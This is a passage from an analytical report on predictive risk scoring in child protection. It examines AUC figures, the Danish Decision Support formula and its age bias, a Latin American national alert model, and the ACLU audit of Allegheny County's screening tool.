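| Place | Cases in the test | Predicted event | How common it was | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Investigated referrals | Removal within two years | About 13% | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Denmark | All usable referrals | Removal within four months | 3.35% | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Ohio | Children on Medicaid in two counties | Removal within one year | About 1% of children | 0.73 to 0.78 |
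| England | Cases in four local authorities | Eight kinds of later contact or escalation | 2% to 17% | Above 0.65 in 10 of 24 models |

The mix of cases alone can change a model's AUC. When the Danish model used only the data available to caseworkers, its AUC was 0.82 among children with a history of agency contact and 0.86 among those without one. Its AUC for all children combined was also 0.86, even though children with a history of contact accounted for two thirds of the referrals and about 93 percent of those that ended in removal.

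The overall AUC is so high because, in about a third of the pairs it counts, the removed child had a history with the agency and the child who stayed at home had none. The model can rank most of these pairs correctly from the history alone. If more people reported families with no history, and few of those reports led to removal, the AUC would probably rise even if the model got no better at ranking children from families known to the agency.

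Allegheny's test excluded referrals that staff had screened out. If those were mostly easy cases, the remaining ones would be harder to rank and the AUC would be lower. The AUC may also depend on how long after the referral an outcome still counts. A removal within weeks may result from an emergency already visible in the referral, while a removal two years later may result from something that had not yet happened when the referral was made.

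The AUC also averages over cut-offs that no agency would choose. The Ohio test, *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* (Gorham, Hardy and colleagues, 2025), used insurance claims and neighbourhood data for 31,518 children, 327 of whom entered out-of-home placement. The best model had an AUC of 0.78. But when only cut-offs that would wrongly flag at most 10 percent of the children who stayed at home were counted, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is again chance. That works out to detecting, on average, about 24 percent of the children who were placed.

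Gorham and colleagues found that one of their four models, a LASSO that did not use race, ranked Black children significantly less accurately than white children within that range. They found no significant difference for the other three models, but only 43 Black children in the data had ever been placed, too few to rule out a difference. Over the full range of scores, all four models performed better for white children.

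Researchers can compare AUCs across methods when they test the methods on the same cases, as in the first table. The gain from a better method in these tests is modest. In Denmark, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03.

### Questionnaires and caseworkers' notes

Two studies compared risk scores filled in by hand with the notes that caseworkers write about the same families, and neither source did well.

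Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a rating form that they say over 30 states have adopted. They used 2,000 Washington State cases whose notes earlier researchers had converted into numbers. The form recorded no risk in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27 percent of cases where they described economic hardship. When the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the form still recorded at least a moderate risk on that item in 45 percent of cases.

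Saxena and colleagues stress that these are not error rates. The same worker wrote both records and may have had good reason for the difference, such as a parent now protecting a child who had been abused. The comparison shows that a model trained on the form would lack some of the information the worker had.

They also trained a model to predict the form's overall risk rating from its individual items. It correctly classified 80 percent of the higher-risk cases and 87 percent of the others. These results are less impressive because the rating and many of the items are the worker's own opinions. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest odds ratio, at 1.52 for each step on the scale. A parent who distrusts the agency could get a higher rating for that reason alone.

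In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether children would be returned to their parents. They studied 277 families at a Midwestern agency that works toward reunification, which happened in more than 80 percent of cases. They trained 14 models on two questionnaires, one completed by parents and one by caseworkers, and on the topics in the caseworkers' notes. The best model using only the questionnaires predicted the outcome correctly for 86.4 percent of families, but it identified only 16.7 percent of those who were not reunited. Another model had the same accuracy because it predicted reunification for every family.

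A model using only the notes identified 35.7 percent of the families who were not reunited, though its overall accuracy was lower, at 70.2 percent. Moon and colleagues conclude that neither source can predict whether a family will be reunited and that agencies should move away from predictive algorithms.

The samples are too small to support such a broad conclusion. The published rates imply that the questionnaire model's test set had 44 families, six of whom were not reunited, so the 16.7 percent it correctly identified was one family. The notes model identified five of the 14 families who were not reunited in its test set. Moon and colleagues compare the models with a predictor that assigns each outcome half the time and so identifies 50 percent of these families. But that predictor would also wrongly flag half of the families who were reunited, whereas the notes model wrongly flagged 23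 percent. The notes seem to contain a weak signal, though even that is uncertain with only 14 families.

Adding text from social workers' reports did not reliably help in the English test either, improving some models and making others worse. Michael Sanders, who led What Works for Children's Social Care and co-wrote the study, had found a clear benefit from text in earlier work in a single borough. He told Community Care that text may become less useful as staff and ways of working change.

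A general-purpose language model can read a referral without training on the agency's files. In a 2025 study listed by the National Children's Advocacy Center, Wilkins and Bennett gave 12 anonymised referrals to ChatGPT and to 581 social workers and asked them to predict what happened next. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of the 12, but the difference was not statistically significant.

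### How far anyone can predict a family's future

Better methods may not help much if the information needed for a good prediction does not exist yet. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers used the same data from a study that had followed children since birth to predict six life outcomes. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's.

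The teams' errors depended strongly on which family they were making predictions about and only weakly on the technique they used, which suggests that no single method caused the errors. Salganik and colleagues conclude that there are practical limits to predicting life outcomes in some settings.

The data came from a research study rather than agency files, so hotline models could be more accurate than this result. Removal may well be easier to predict, because the agency that makes the decision has records of its earlier ones. Rosholm and colleagues found that a model with only seven variables still had an AUC of about 0.82. Six of the variables describe earlier referrals, services and removals, and the seventh is whether the child lives with a parent. *Better Together* reports that most of the Colorado model's predictive power also came from the household's past contact with child protection.

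### Predicting removal is not the same as finding maltreatment

An AUC of 0.87 for removal does not show whether a model can identify maltreated children whom caseworkers leave at home, or children they remove without good reason. The oracle test implies that a model could improve its AUC by reproducing caseworkers' mistakes more closely.

Rosholm and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at the children's outcomes in 2018. Young people with scores of 9 or 10 had 8.4 times the odds of having been charged with an offence as those with scores of 1 or 2, and 5.9 times the odds of having been a victim of crime. Children with high scores also had more mental illness, damaged teeth and unauthorised absence from school. The pattern was similar when caseworkers had taken no action within four months, so removal cannot explain it.

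The scores identify children in difficulty, but not necessarily maltreated ones. A teenager may face criminal charges for reasons that have little to do with the parents' behavior. Rosholm and colleagues say that the association is necessary but not sufficient, and that they cannot claim to predict maltreatment directly.

The researchers also looked for children whom caseworkers might have missed. Among referrals that led to no action within four months, 15.2 percent led to a support service or removal in the following eight months. The researchers treat these as caseworkers' errors, although a family's situation can get worse in the meantime. They write in their introduction that more than 60 percent of these cases had scores in the top fifth, but their detailed results show this only for the children whom officials later removed. For all the cases, the figure is about 31 percent, compared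 with the 20 percent expected by chance.

Using such a model in practice could also start the feedback loop described earlier, because caseworkers' decisions directly affect the outcome it predicts. Rosholm and colleagues warn that a retrained model might then appear more accurate without detecting maltreatment any better.

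## Audits of national models in Denmark and Latin America

Developers who test their own model on old records usually publish how well it ranks children, but outsiders cannot check the figure. Two groups of auditors were able to examine models built on national data more closely. In Denmark, the auditors had the model's formula but none of the records behind it. In Latin America, the auditors had broad access to the records, but their report stayed unpublished for six years.

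### How the Danish score works

Danish social workers have 24 hours to make a first assessment of each report about a child, and the number of reports rose by about 42 percent between 2015 and 2019. VIA University College and Aarhus University built a model called Decision Support to help with that assessment. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited the first version in *Failing Our Youngest* after obtaining its formula through a freedom of information request. The developers declined to share the code or their test results, though the principal investigator described the main steps by email. The auditors could calculate a score for any hypothetical child using the formula alone.

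The developers started with about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015 and checked whether at least one of three things had happened within 180 days of each: the child was living outside the home, the authorities had received a severe report, or the municipality had started a preventive measure. Severe reports concerned physical or sexual abuse, a crime committed by the child, or a parent's substance abuse. Preventive measures range from practical help for the family to a place in a youth club, and Hansen and colleagues could not find out which ones the developers had counted.

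LASSO, the method later used for the second version of the AFST, selected nine inputs from almost 300 variables. An ordinary linear regression then set their weights. To score a child, the model subtracts the average from each input, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values vary) and multiplies by the weight. It adds the nine results to a starting value of 0.1175. The last column below shows each weight divided by the standard deviation, which is how much one more year, report or measure changes the sum.

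| Input | Average in the data | Effect of one more |
|---|---|---|
| Child's age in years | 9.63 | +0.011 |
| Earlier reports, past 90 days | 0.49 | +0.012 |
| Earlier reports, past 180 days | 0.77 | +0.033 |
| Report concerns a crime by the child | 1.3% of reports | +0.060 |
| Report concerns physical or sexual abuse | 2.1% of reports | +0.148 |
| Report concerns a parent's substance abuse | 6.2% of reports | +0.102 |
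| Measures started, past 180 days | 0.03 | +0.065 |
| Placements outside the home, past year | 0.03 | −0.001 |
| Placements outside the home, past 5 years | 0.07 | +0.028 |

Social workers saw a score from 1 to 10 instead of the sum. The developers had sorted the predictions for past reports and cut them into ten equal groups, which gave these limits:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
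|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.0094 | 0.0421 | 0.0649 | 0.0879 | 0.1103 | 0.1312 | 0.1450 | 0.1863 | 0.2367 | none |

In the middle of the scale, two more years of age are enough to raise a child's score by about one step.

### A teenager with no history and a newborn in danger

Hansen and colleagues compared a 17-year-old who had never been the subject of a report with a newborn whose parents had been reported for substance abuse. The teenager scored 8 and the newborn scored 6.

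| Part of the sum | 17-year-old, no history | Newborn, parental substance abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.1175 | 0.1175 |
| Age | +0.0826 | −0.1080 |
| Reports in past 90 days | −0.0057 | +0.0059 |
| Reports in past 180 days | −0.0252 | +0.0074 |
| Report of parental substance abuse | −0.0063 | +0.0957 |
| Other five inputs | −0.0077 | −0.0077 |
| Sum | 0.1552 | 0.1108 |
| Score | 8 | 6 |

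The result is due to age, which adds 0.191 more to the teenager's sum than to the newborn's. The report about the parents offsets only 0.146 of that difference. If the same report had concerned a 17-year-old, the sum would have been 0.301 and the score 10.

The comparison probably understates the problem, even though the model would never score a teenager without a report, since a report triggers the scoring. Hansen and colleagues counted the current report among the newborn's recent reports, and the developers almost certainly did not. The description of the inputs refers to "prior" reports, and the average for the past 90 days is only 0.49. If each report in the data had counted itself, the average would be at least 1.

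If the current report is left out, the "no history" teenager is simply a teenager with a first report of an ordinary kind, and the newborn's score falls to 4. The formula gives these scores for a first report under each way of counting:

| First report | Current report counted | Current report not counted |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old, not one of the three listed types | 9 | 8 |
| Newborn, parental substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
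| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| Two-year-old, neglect | 2 | 1 |

Hansen and colleagues report that a one-year-old who has been physically or sexually abused scores the same as a 17-year-old with no history. The one-year-old scores two steps lower by the second way of counting.

### Why age carries so much weight

Danish authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home. Hansen and colleagues think this explains why the model gives age so much weight, and they note that young children may be unable to tell anyone what is happening to them. They suggest that adding unreported children to the training data might have kept the model from relying so heavily on age. This remedy seems doubtful. Most of the added children would count as safe, and a larger share of them would be young than among the reported children, so the link between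 age and the outcome could get stronger.

The definition of the outcome probably also contributes to older children's higher scores. A crime by the child counts as a severe report, and teenagers commit more crimes than young children. The model may therefore predict its own outcome quite well for teenagers but still be a poor guide to who is in danger. The auditors did not have the training data, so they could not check whether 17-year-olds with a score of 8 had the three outcomes more often than babies with a score of 4.

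But a correct prediction of that kind would not make the tool suitable for its purpose, which was to help a social worker judge whether a child is at risk. A baby with addicted parents depends on them far more than a 17-year-old does. Hansen and colleagues call the result age discrimination and advise municipalities not to use the model or others like it.

The auditors also expect poorer families to get higher scores, because municipalities with more poverty start more preventive measures (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match). The nine inputs don't include income, and the auditors had no data on individual families, so they could not test this.

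### Other faults in the Danish model

Hansen and colleagues found that the developers had standardised the variables using averages and standard deviations calculated before they set aside the test records, so information from the test set could leak into the training. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which similar mistakes changed the AUC by as much as 0.35.

The effect was probably tiny in this case. An average over 120,000 reports hardly differs from one over the 84,000 used for training, and rescaling the inputs does not change the predictions of an ordinary linear regression. The rescaling could only have affected which variables LASSO selected. The way the developers split the records is a more plausible problem. *Mitigerende foranstaltninger* (2021), a document from TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, the Aarhus research centre behind the project, describes a random split by report.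 Reports about the same child could therefore appear in both the training and test data, much as siblings did in the first Allegheny test, although a model with nine inputs has little capacity to memorise individual children.

The document reports an AUC of about 0.75 for the model and acknowledges that the developers published no analysis of its predictions. It also states that they tried only one type of model for the pilot, whereas Hansen and colleagues describe three. This discrepancy is hard to resolve because nobody outside the project can see the code.

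The overlap between inputs and outcome is a more serious fault. Three of the nine inputs record whether the current report is severe, and one of the outcomes is another severe report within 180 days. If neighbours or a school reported the same problem repeatedly, the prediction would look successful whether or not the child's situation had become worse. Hansen and colleagues call the overlap a self-fulfilling prophecy, which slightly overstates the problem because the model does not count the current report as the outcome. If it did, every report of physical or sexual abuse would be a positive case, and the weight on such reports would be several times larger than it is.

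The auditors seem mistaken when they object that a placement in the past year lowers the score while one in the past five years raises it. Any placement in the past year also falls within the past five years, so the two effects together raise the sum by about 0.027.

Because the model converts its sums to ranks, a score of 10 out of 10 is easy to misread as near certainty. A score of 10 starts at a sum of 0.237, so a child can get the highest score with a predicted chance of about 24 percent. In a regression like this one, where the inputs are measured from their averages, the starting value is close to the overall share of positive cases, which suggests that about 12 percent of reports led to one of the three outcomes. Hansen and colleagues guessed that the share was roughly 70 percent, but they compared the number of children reported in a year with the number receiving preventive measures,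 which doesn't measure how many reports led to one of those outcomes.

About half of the social workers' own final ratings in the pilot were 5, 6 or 7, whereas the model's scores were designed to spread evenly from 1 to 10. If a worker rated a case 6 and the model scored it 9, part of the difference could have come from how the worker used the scale rather than from a different view of the risk.

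### The pilot with 208 cases

From November 2018 to February 2019, social workers in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tried the tool on 208 cases. They first rated the child's risk, then saw the model's score and could change their rating, which they did in 21 percent of cases, or about 44.

In one case, someone had reported suspected neglect of a two-year-old. The social worker rated the risk at 9, the model gave it a 1, and the worker kept the 9. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the model's score came from the child's age alone, because any earlier report, measure or placement would have raised it to at least 2. Applying the formula confirms this, giving a sum of −0.013. The neglect report did not affect the score because the model counted only three types of report, and neglect was not one of them.

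By contrast, another worker, assessing a 16-year-old who had been reported for a crime, raised the risk rating from 4 to 8 after seeing the model's score of 10. Nobody knows which number was more accurate in either case, because the pilot did not establish what had happened to the children. The changed ratings show that the score influenced people, but not whether it improved their judgement.

Hansen and colleagues describe the tool as influencing the lives of vulnerable children. But according to the developers' account, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Baggrund for juridiske analyser* (2022), workers saw the scores only after they had finished handling the case, so the pilot affected no decisions about families. The two-year-old was therefore never at risk of being turned away because of the score of 1. It also means that workers changed their ratings when no decision depended on them,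 and they might have been more cautious, or more deferential, when making real decisions.

When workers disagreed with the model, they had little information to help them resolve the disagreement. The developers trained them in the model's limits beforehand but did not explain individual scores, so a worker could not have seen that the score of 1 came from the child's age. Workers also said in interviews that they ask separately whether the child is safe now and what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help, and a single score cannot answer both questions.

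Hansen and colleagues object that families never learned that an algorithm had scored them. The developers partly accept this. Their later impact assessment found that the project should have told families that it was using their data. The project notified the families afterwards and deleted the data by the end of March 2021, but the developers maintain that they did not need consent.

### What happened to the Danish project

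The developers planned a second pilot, in which the score would be used in real casework, and then a randomised trial, but criticism began before they reached either stage. Ratner and Schrøder recount in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* that a magazine working with a science student found the age bias during a public controversy in 2020 and 2021, before the 2024 audit. In 2021, a legal scholar questioned whether it was lawful to test the tool on real cases.

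The legal argument concerned how much information an authority may gather. Danish officials must consider in each case which information they need, but the tool retrieved the same set of records every time. A minor concern about a child could therefore lead the municipality to look up more about the family than the case justified. Poul Schmith, a law firm hired by the project, reviewed this objection and saw no need to change the tool, but added that more specific criticism might alter its view.

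TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) explains that the team decided as a precaution not to test the tool on real cases. A new Children's Act was due in April 2023, and the team did not expect to settle the legal question before then. The project manager told Ratner and Schrøder that the law firm's approval was "not solid enough ground" and that going ahead would bring even more criticism. The project stopped before the tool was used on real cases because of doubts about its legality and legitimacy, not because a test had shown that the scores harmed children.

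By then the team had a new model. An undated recruitment document, TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Invitation til at deltage i projekt Underretninger i Fokus*, describes one based on about 367,000 reports, with a separate short-term score for urgent danger. The center's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023) then describes a version that predicts placement outside the home within 12 months and adjusts the score for age, so that a 10 means the child is in the top tenth of reported children in the same age group. Workers would also see which information raised or lowered the score.

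Ranking children within their age group addresses the auditors' main complaint, because a teenager no longer outranks a baby just by being older. It creates a smaller problem because the same score represents different chances of placement at different ages. A manager deciding which of two families to visit first could not simply compare a baby's 8 with a teenager's 8.

The 2023 plan was to test the new version only on fictitious cases and end the project in late 2024. A university database now lists the project as finished, along with an article from it, *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk* (2024). Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection between 2017 and 2022 and found that none was fully implemented.

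### A Latin American model that scores every child

The Danish model scored a child only after someone had reported them, but a national alert system in Latin America scored 3.9 million children whether or not anyone had raised a concern. It used 280 variables from seven sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggested an alert for every child at or above the 95th percentile of estimated risk.

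Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined the model in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for social and family policy. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard disclosed the main findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They withhold the names of the country and the funder because of confidentiality obligations, so no one else can check the findings against the original report.

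When the government first announced the system, Eticas publicly warned that the model would work as a poverty detector, so it was not neutral when it began the audit. The 2026 paper also argues that funders should require independent evaluations, which Eticas conducts. Still, unlike the Danish auditors, Eticas worked with the data itself, and several of its findings simply describe how the developers built the model.

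The first concerns the label the model predicts, which is entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The Eticas team tested five candidate labels and found that this one had been chosen because the model could predict it best, even though another was closer to a violation of the child's rights, which the system was meant to prevent.

Predictability is a poor basis for choosing between labels, because the easiest event to predict probably depends most on the agency's existing records. It is still reasonable to want a predictable label, and the AFST's developers also gave up on outcomes that were too rare to model. But many children suffer serious harm without ever being separated from their families, because programmes are full, judges decide against it or the agency never hears of them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the model directs caseworkers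 to children who resemble past cases, and they recommend telling every user what the score actually predicts.

### What an AUC of 0.94 means when the event is rare

The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, the highest of any model discussed so far. Separation was rare, however, affecting about 3 in every 1,000 children. At the cut-off for alerts, the model detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated. For every million children, the figures work out as follows:

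| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,190 | 47,810 | 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 810 | 949,190 | 950,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,000 children the model flags, 2,190 are separated from their families, so its precision is about 4 percent. It misses the other 810 of the 3,000 children who are separated.

The false positive rate is only 4.8 percent, but it applies to nearly a million children. As in the Danish register study, the AUC is probably high because most children in a whole population have no history, and the model can easily rank them below those the agency already knows. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of the event inflates the AUC, but rarity on its own does not change it. Ranking is harder for a hotline model because someone has already raised a concern about every child it scores.

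The low precision also results largely from the cut-off. Even a perfect model that flagged 50,000 children would be right about only 3,000 of them, or 6 percent. The Latin American model does reasonably well by that standard, and a child it flags is nearly 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child. To improve precision, an agency would have to flag fewer children, and it would then miss more of those who are later separated.

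Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommended showing users of the scores the detection rate instead of the AUC. They worried that a caseworker told the model was "94 percent accurate" would ignore children without an alert. The detection rate would help with that, but it does not reflect the 47,810 false alarms. Caseworkers also need the precision, particularly if an alert leads to anything more intrusive than an offer of help. A family has more reason to object to an unnecessary investigation than to an unnecessary offer of a nursery place.

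### Which children the model flagged

The auditors used the Aequitas toolkit to compare how often the model flagged different groups as high-risk. The published figures are ratios, and a higher ratio means the model flagged the group more often.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Ages 0 to 3 | 0.77 |
| Ages 14 to 17 | 1.8 |
| Citizens compared with foreign children | 1.62 |
| Indigenous children | 1.0 |
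| Non-indigenous children | 0.78 |
| Records include information about the mother | 2.2 |
| Records include information about the father | 0.35 |
| A family member has been through the child protection agency | Almost 9 |

Scores were also higher for parents with less education and in municipalities with lower incomes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard take this as confirmation that the model detects poverty. They give no figures for these relationships, so it is hard to say whether poverty dominated the score or was one influence among many.

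The groups may differ in how often children are separated from their families, so these differences are not in themselves errors. Checking whether the model was less accurate for one group requires detection rates and false positive rates for each, which the 2026 paper does not include. The audit recommended producing these figures.

The result for foreign children is the most worrying because missing data probably explains it. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the agencies' databases may hold little or nothing about them. The model flagged citizens more often, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider migrant children the group most plausibly at higher risk. If Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right, the model underestimated the risk to these children because the state had few records of them, whereas the usual worry is that agencies watch vulnerable families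 too closely.

The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but it still flagged indigenous children about 1.3 times as often as others. Other variables can stand in for group membership, as the public clinic example showed. Leaving out indigenous status also made the difference harder to monitor, and Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation.

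The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard read this imbalance as an assumption that risk comes from the mother, but it may equally reflect what the agencies had recorded. In either case, a mother's difficulties could affect the score through many more variables than a father's.

### Scoring children who were absent from the training data

The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children whose parents they had no information about, out of both the training and the test data. The AUC and the 73 percent detection rate therefore do not apply to these children, even though the system scored them every month.

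The omission also affects Eticas's comparison by age, which used the test data. The ratio of 1.8 for ages 14 to 17 therefore presumably describes only 14- and 15-year-olds. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the model extrapolated from younger children. That may work tolerably well for a 16-year-old, but it is much riskier for a child with no recorded parents, who might be a recent migrant or already living apart from the family.

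Some of the weights were based on very few children. A mother's substance abuse appeared in 0.3 percent of the training records and a mother's mental disability in almost none, yet both had a large effect on the score. The auditors recommended removing such variables and setting aside places for these children under explicit rules. The case for removal is weaker for substance abuse, because 0.3 percent of a dataset of 3.9 million is still about 11,700 children, which could be enough for a usable estimate.

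The audit examined the model and its data, but the published findings do not cover what local offices did with the alerts or whether the flagged children were better off afterwards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard include no response from the developers. They cannot say whether anyone adopted their recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children.

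## The independent audit of the Allegheny tool

The ACLU requested and received the AFST's weights and the records behind the model from Allegheny County. It analysed them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit. Truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used HRDAG's work. These outside auditors were free to publish, and their audit appeared in June 2023.

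### What the county supplied

The county provided anonymised records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each referral, with about 800 variables. They closely matched the records used to build the tool's second version, with a few thousand extra and a small number missing. The county also supplied weights for several versions of the tool and three months of data from its live use in early 2021.

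The auditors ran most of their tests on V2.1, the model in use when they received the data in July 2021. It was a slightly updated form of the second version and may be the model that Rittenhouse and colleagues call the third. The county had adopted V3 by the time the audit came out, but the auditors had information only about its weights and design, with no training data or records of its use.

The auditors were independent of the county but not neutral. They call child welfare the "family regulation system", on the grounds that it often harms poor families and families of colour. But their figures come from the county's data, so the county could check them. The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time the audit came out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services does not cite the audit in its April 2024 review of research on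 such tools. The official side of the argument therefore comes mostly from county documents and from what the county and the developers told reporters.

### One score for a whole household

The audit's main example is a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. The referral names the 5-year-old as the alleged victim. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the 5-year-old's. Under the high-risk rule, the screener sees only a label and the default is to investigate, even though the alleged victim has a low score.

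Using the highest score raises the result for many families with more than one child. Each step on the scale covers five percent of the records, so about 15 percent of individual children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one child reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, with two children and about 39 percent with three. Siblings share much of their family's history, so the real increase is smaller.

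The increase was larger for Black households. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except for scores of 1 and 20. When each household received a single label, 33 percent of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. For referrals with five or more individual records, the shares were 47.4 and 30 percent.

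The ACLU concluded that family size does not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size. But the auditors could count only the children on a referral, not the adults, and an adult's jail or treatment record can raise a child's score. They also followed the county in classifying a household as Black if the records listed at least one person in it as Black. A referral that names more people is more likely to meet this definition and more likely to include someone whose record raises the score, so some of the gap may come from the definition.

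The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy child by child. When the auditors tested the household score or label instead, they sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial differences. They also used the cross-AUC, which compares children from different groups. The invented scores below show why it can reveal something an ordinary AUC does not.

| | Scores of removed children | Scores of children who stayed at home |
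|---|---|---|
| Black children | 20 and 16 | 15 and 10 |
| White children | 14 and 9 | 8 and 4 |

Within each group, both removed children score higher than both children who stayed at home, so each group has a perfect AUC of 1. But if we pair each removed white child with each Black child who stayed at home, the removed child scores higher in only one of the four pairs (14 against 10), so the cross-AUC is 0.25. Comparing children across groups is closer to how the county uses the tool, since it applies the same cut-off to everyone.

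The auditors found significantly worse cross-AUC results for Black people than for others, regardless of how they combined the scores. Some difference in cross-AUC, as in false positive rates, is likely whenever removal rates differ between groups. The auditors declined to use these measures to decide whether the tool is "fair", partly because removal is the agency's own action.

The county has a reasonable case for looking beyond the alleged victim. Its staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the tool existed, and its documents call the choice of which child to label as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". An investigator will visit the whole household anyway. But this doesn't justify hiding the individual scores. A screener who saw scores of 5, 10 and 18 would at least know to ask about the eldest. In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says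 it may replace the single score with several for different outcomes, but that would not tell the screener which child a score belonged to.

### More records, hardly more accuracy

The county adopted the AFST partly to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". The auditors retrained the model without some of that information to see how much it contributed. They were particularly interested in records that are more common in Black households.

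| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Excluding the juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. The model would give the higher score to the correct child in about two fewer of every 1,000 pairs of one child removed from home and one who stayed. Among families with a juvenile probation record, the share labelled high-risk would fall by more than 10 percent. Excluding the behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction services, also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

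The ACLU concludes that the county could have chosen among several models of nearly equal accuracy, so it did not need these records to make the model accurate. The developers' method supports this conclusion, because they picked the simplest version of the model whose AUC was within one standard error of the highest. They were willing to lose a little measured accuracy for simplicity, and could have accepted a similar loss to avoid a variable that was three times as common in Black households.

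A variable that barely affects the AUC can still matter a great deal to one family. The auditors found several pairs of records that were identical in everything the model considered, except that the alleged perpetrator in one had a behavioural health history. The record with the history scored zero to three points higher. Three more points would move a child from 15 to 18, where the default is an investigation. Several pairs are too few to show how often this happened.

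County officials have said that the algorithm uses only data social workers can already look up (Ho and Burke, Associated Press, *Not magic*, 2023). Putnam-Hornstein defended the tool more strongly, saying in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (2023) that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerised or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use.

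She is probably right that these things can matter to a child's safety. But the auditors measured what the records add to this particular model, which already uses many other variables. A parent's addiction may be highly relevant even though a note that the parent once used a county service adds almost nothing to the model.

### Inputs that never change

Some of the AFST's variables record whether a person has ever been in a particular system. The jail variable counts any stay in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether the person was convicted. A parent jailed there for one night at 19 would still have it on record at 40. The ACLU argues that such variables cast "permanent suspicion" on families and give them no way to recover.

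A family's score can still fall while the jail variable stays the same, because counts of recent referrals go down as time passes. The public benefits figures in the table above need careful reading because they describe the 2010 to 2014 records, and the developers had dropped some of the benefits variables before the version the auditors tested.

Retraining the model without any of the "ever" variables reduced the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. For referrals with five or more records, the gap between Black and other households in the share recommended for investigation fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The reduction was probably small because the remaining variables overlap with the ones the auditors removed, as in the earlier example of the public clinic. The better argument for dropping permanent inputs is that a parent should not remain under suspicion for an old arrest when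 the model does almost as well without it.

Families also have little chance to correct a mistake. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer, told the ABA Journal that her organisation knew of no agency that gives parents or their lawyers the score. The underlying data may contain errors. The auditors note that Colorado's public benefits database, a source for a similar tool there, has had systematic errors for decades. Allegheny's screeners can't easily spot such errors because they don't see the exact values behind a score.

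The developers told Ho and Burke that their work is transparent, and the county's website has a 241-page report with the variables and calculations. That is more than many agencies publish, and it helps researchers, but a parent would not learn from it what the county's records contained about them. The model also gives an old jail record the same weight every time. A screener could find the same record without the tool, but could decide that an arrest 20 years ago no longer matters.

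### The "rather arbitrary" threshold

In a footnote to their 2017 report on the first version of the AFST, the developers described their statistical threshold for keeping a variable as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error". When Ho and Burke asked about it, the developers replied only that the footnote referred to their exploration, over five years earlier, of more than 800 features.

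Statisticians often choose thresholds this way, and the footnote does not describe the model that the auditors tested. The second version used LASSO with a stated rule for how many variables to keep. But the auditors' objection would apply even to a carefully chosen threshold. They point out that a different threshold could have changed whether a behavioural health diagnosis or a history of public benefits affected a family's chance of being investigated.

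County officials would probably have had to defend in public a written rule that counted a parent's psychiatric diagnosis in favour of an investigation, but a model can include the same preference as one weight among many. The ACLU cites Mulligan and Bamberger's argument that agencies hand over policy decisions when they buy algorithms from outside developers. Those decisions then escape the legal requirement that an agency's actions must not be "arbitrary and capricious".

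Evidence from other counties partly supports this view. Ho and Burke report that the same developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of the Los Angeles tool because of community concerns about racial bias, but kept using both in the Pittsburgh area. Accuracy alone can't explain that difference. The head of the Los Angeles agency could not explain how its tool worked, and a spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, said the county did not have details of its tool's variables and weights.

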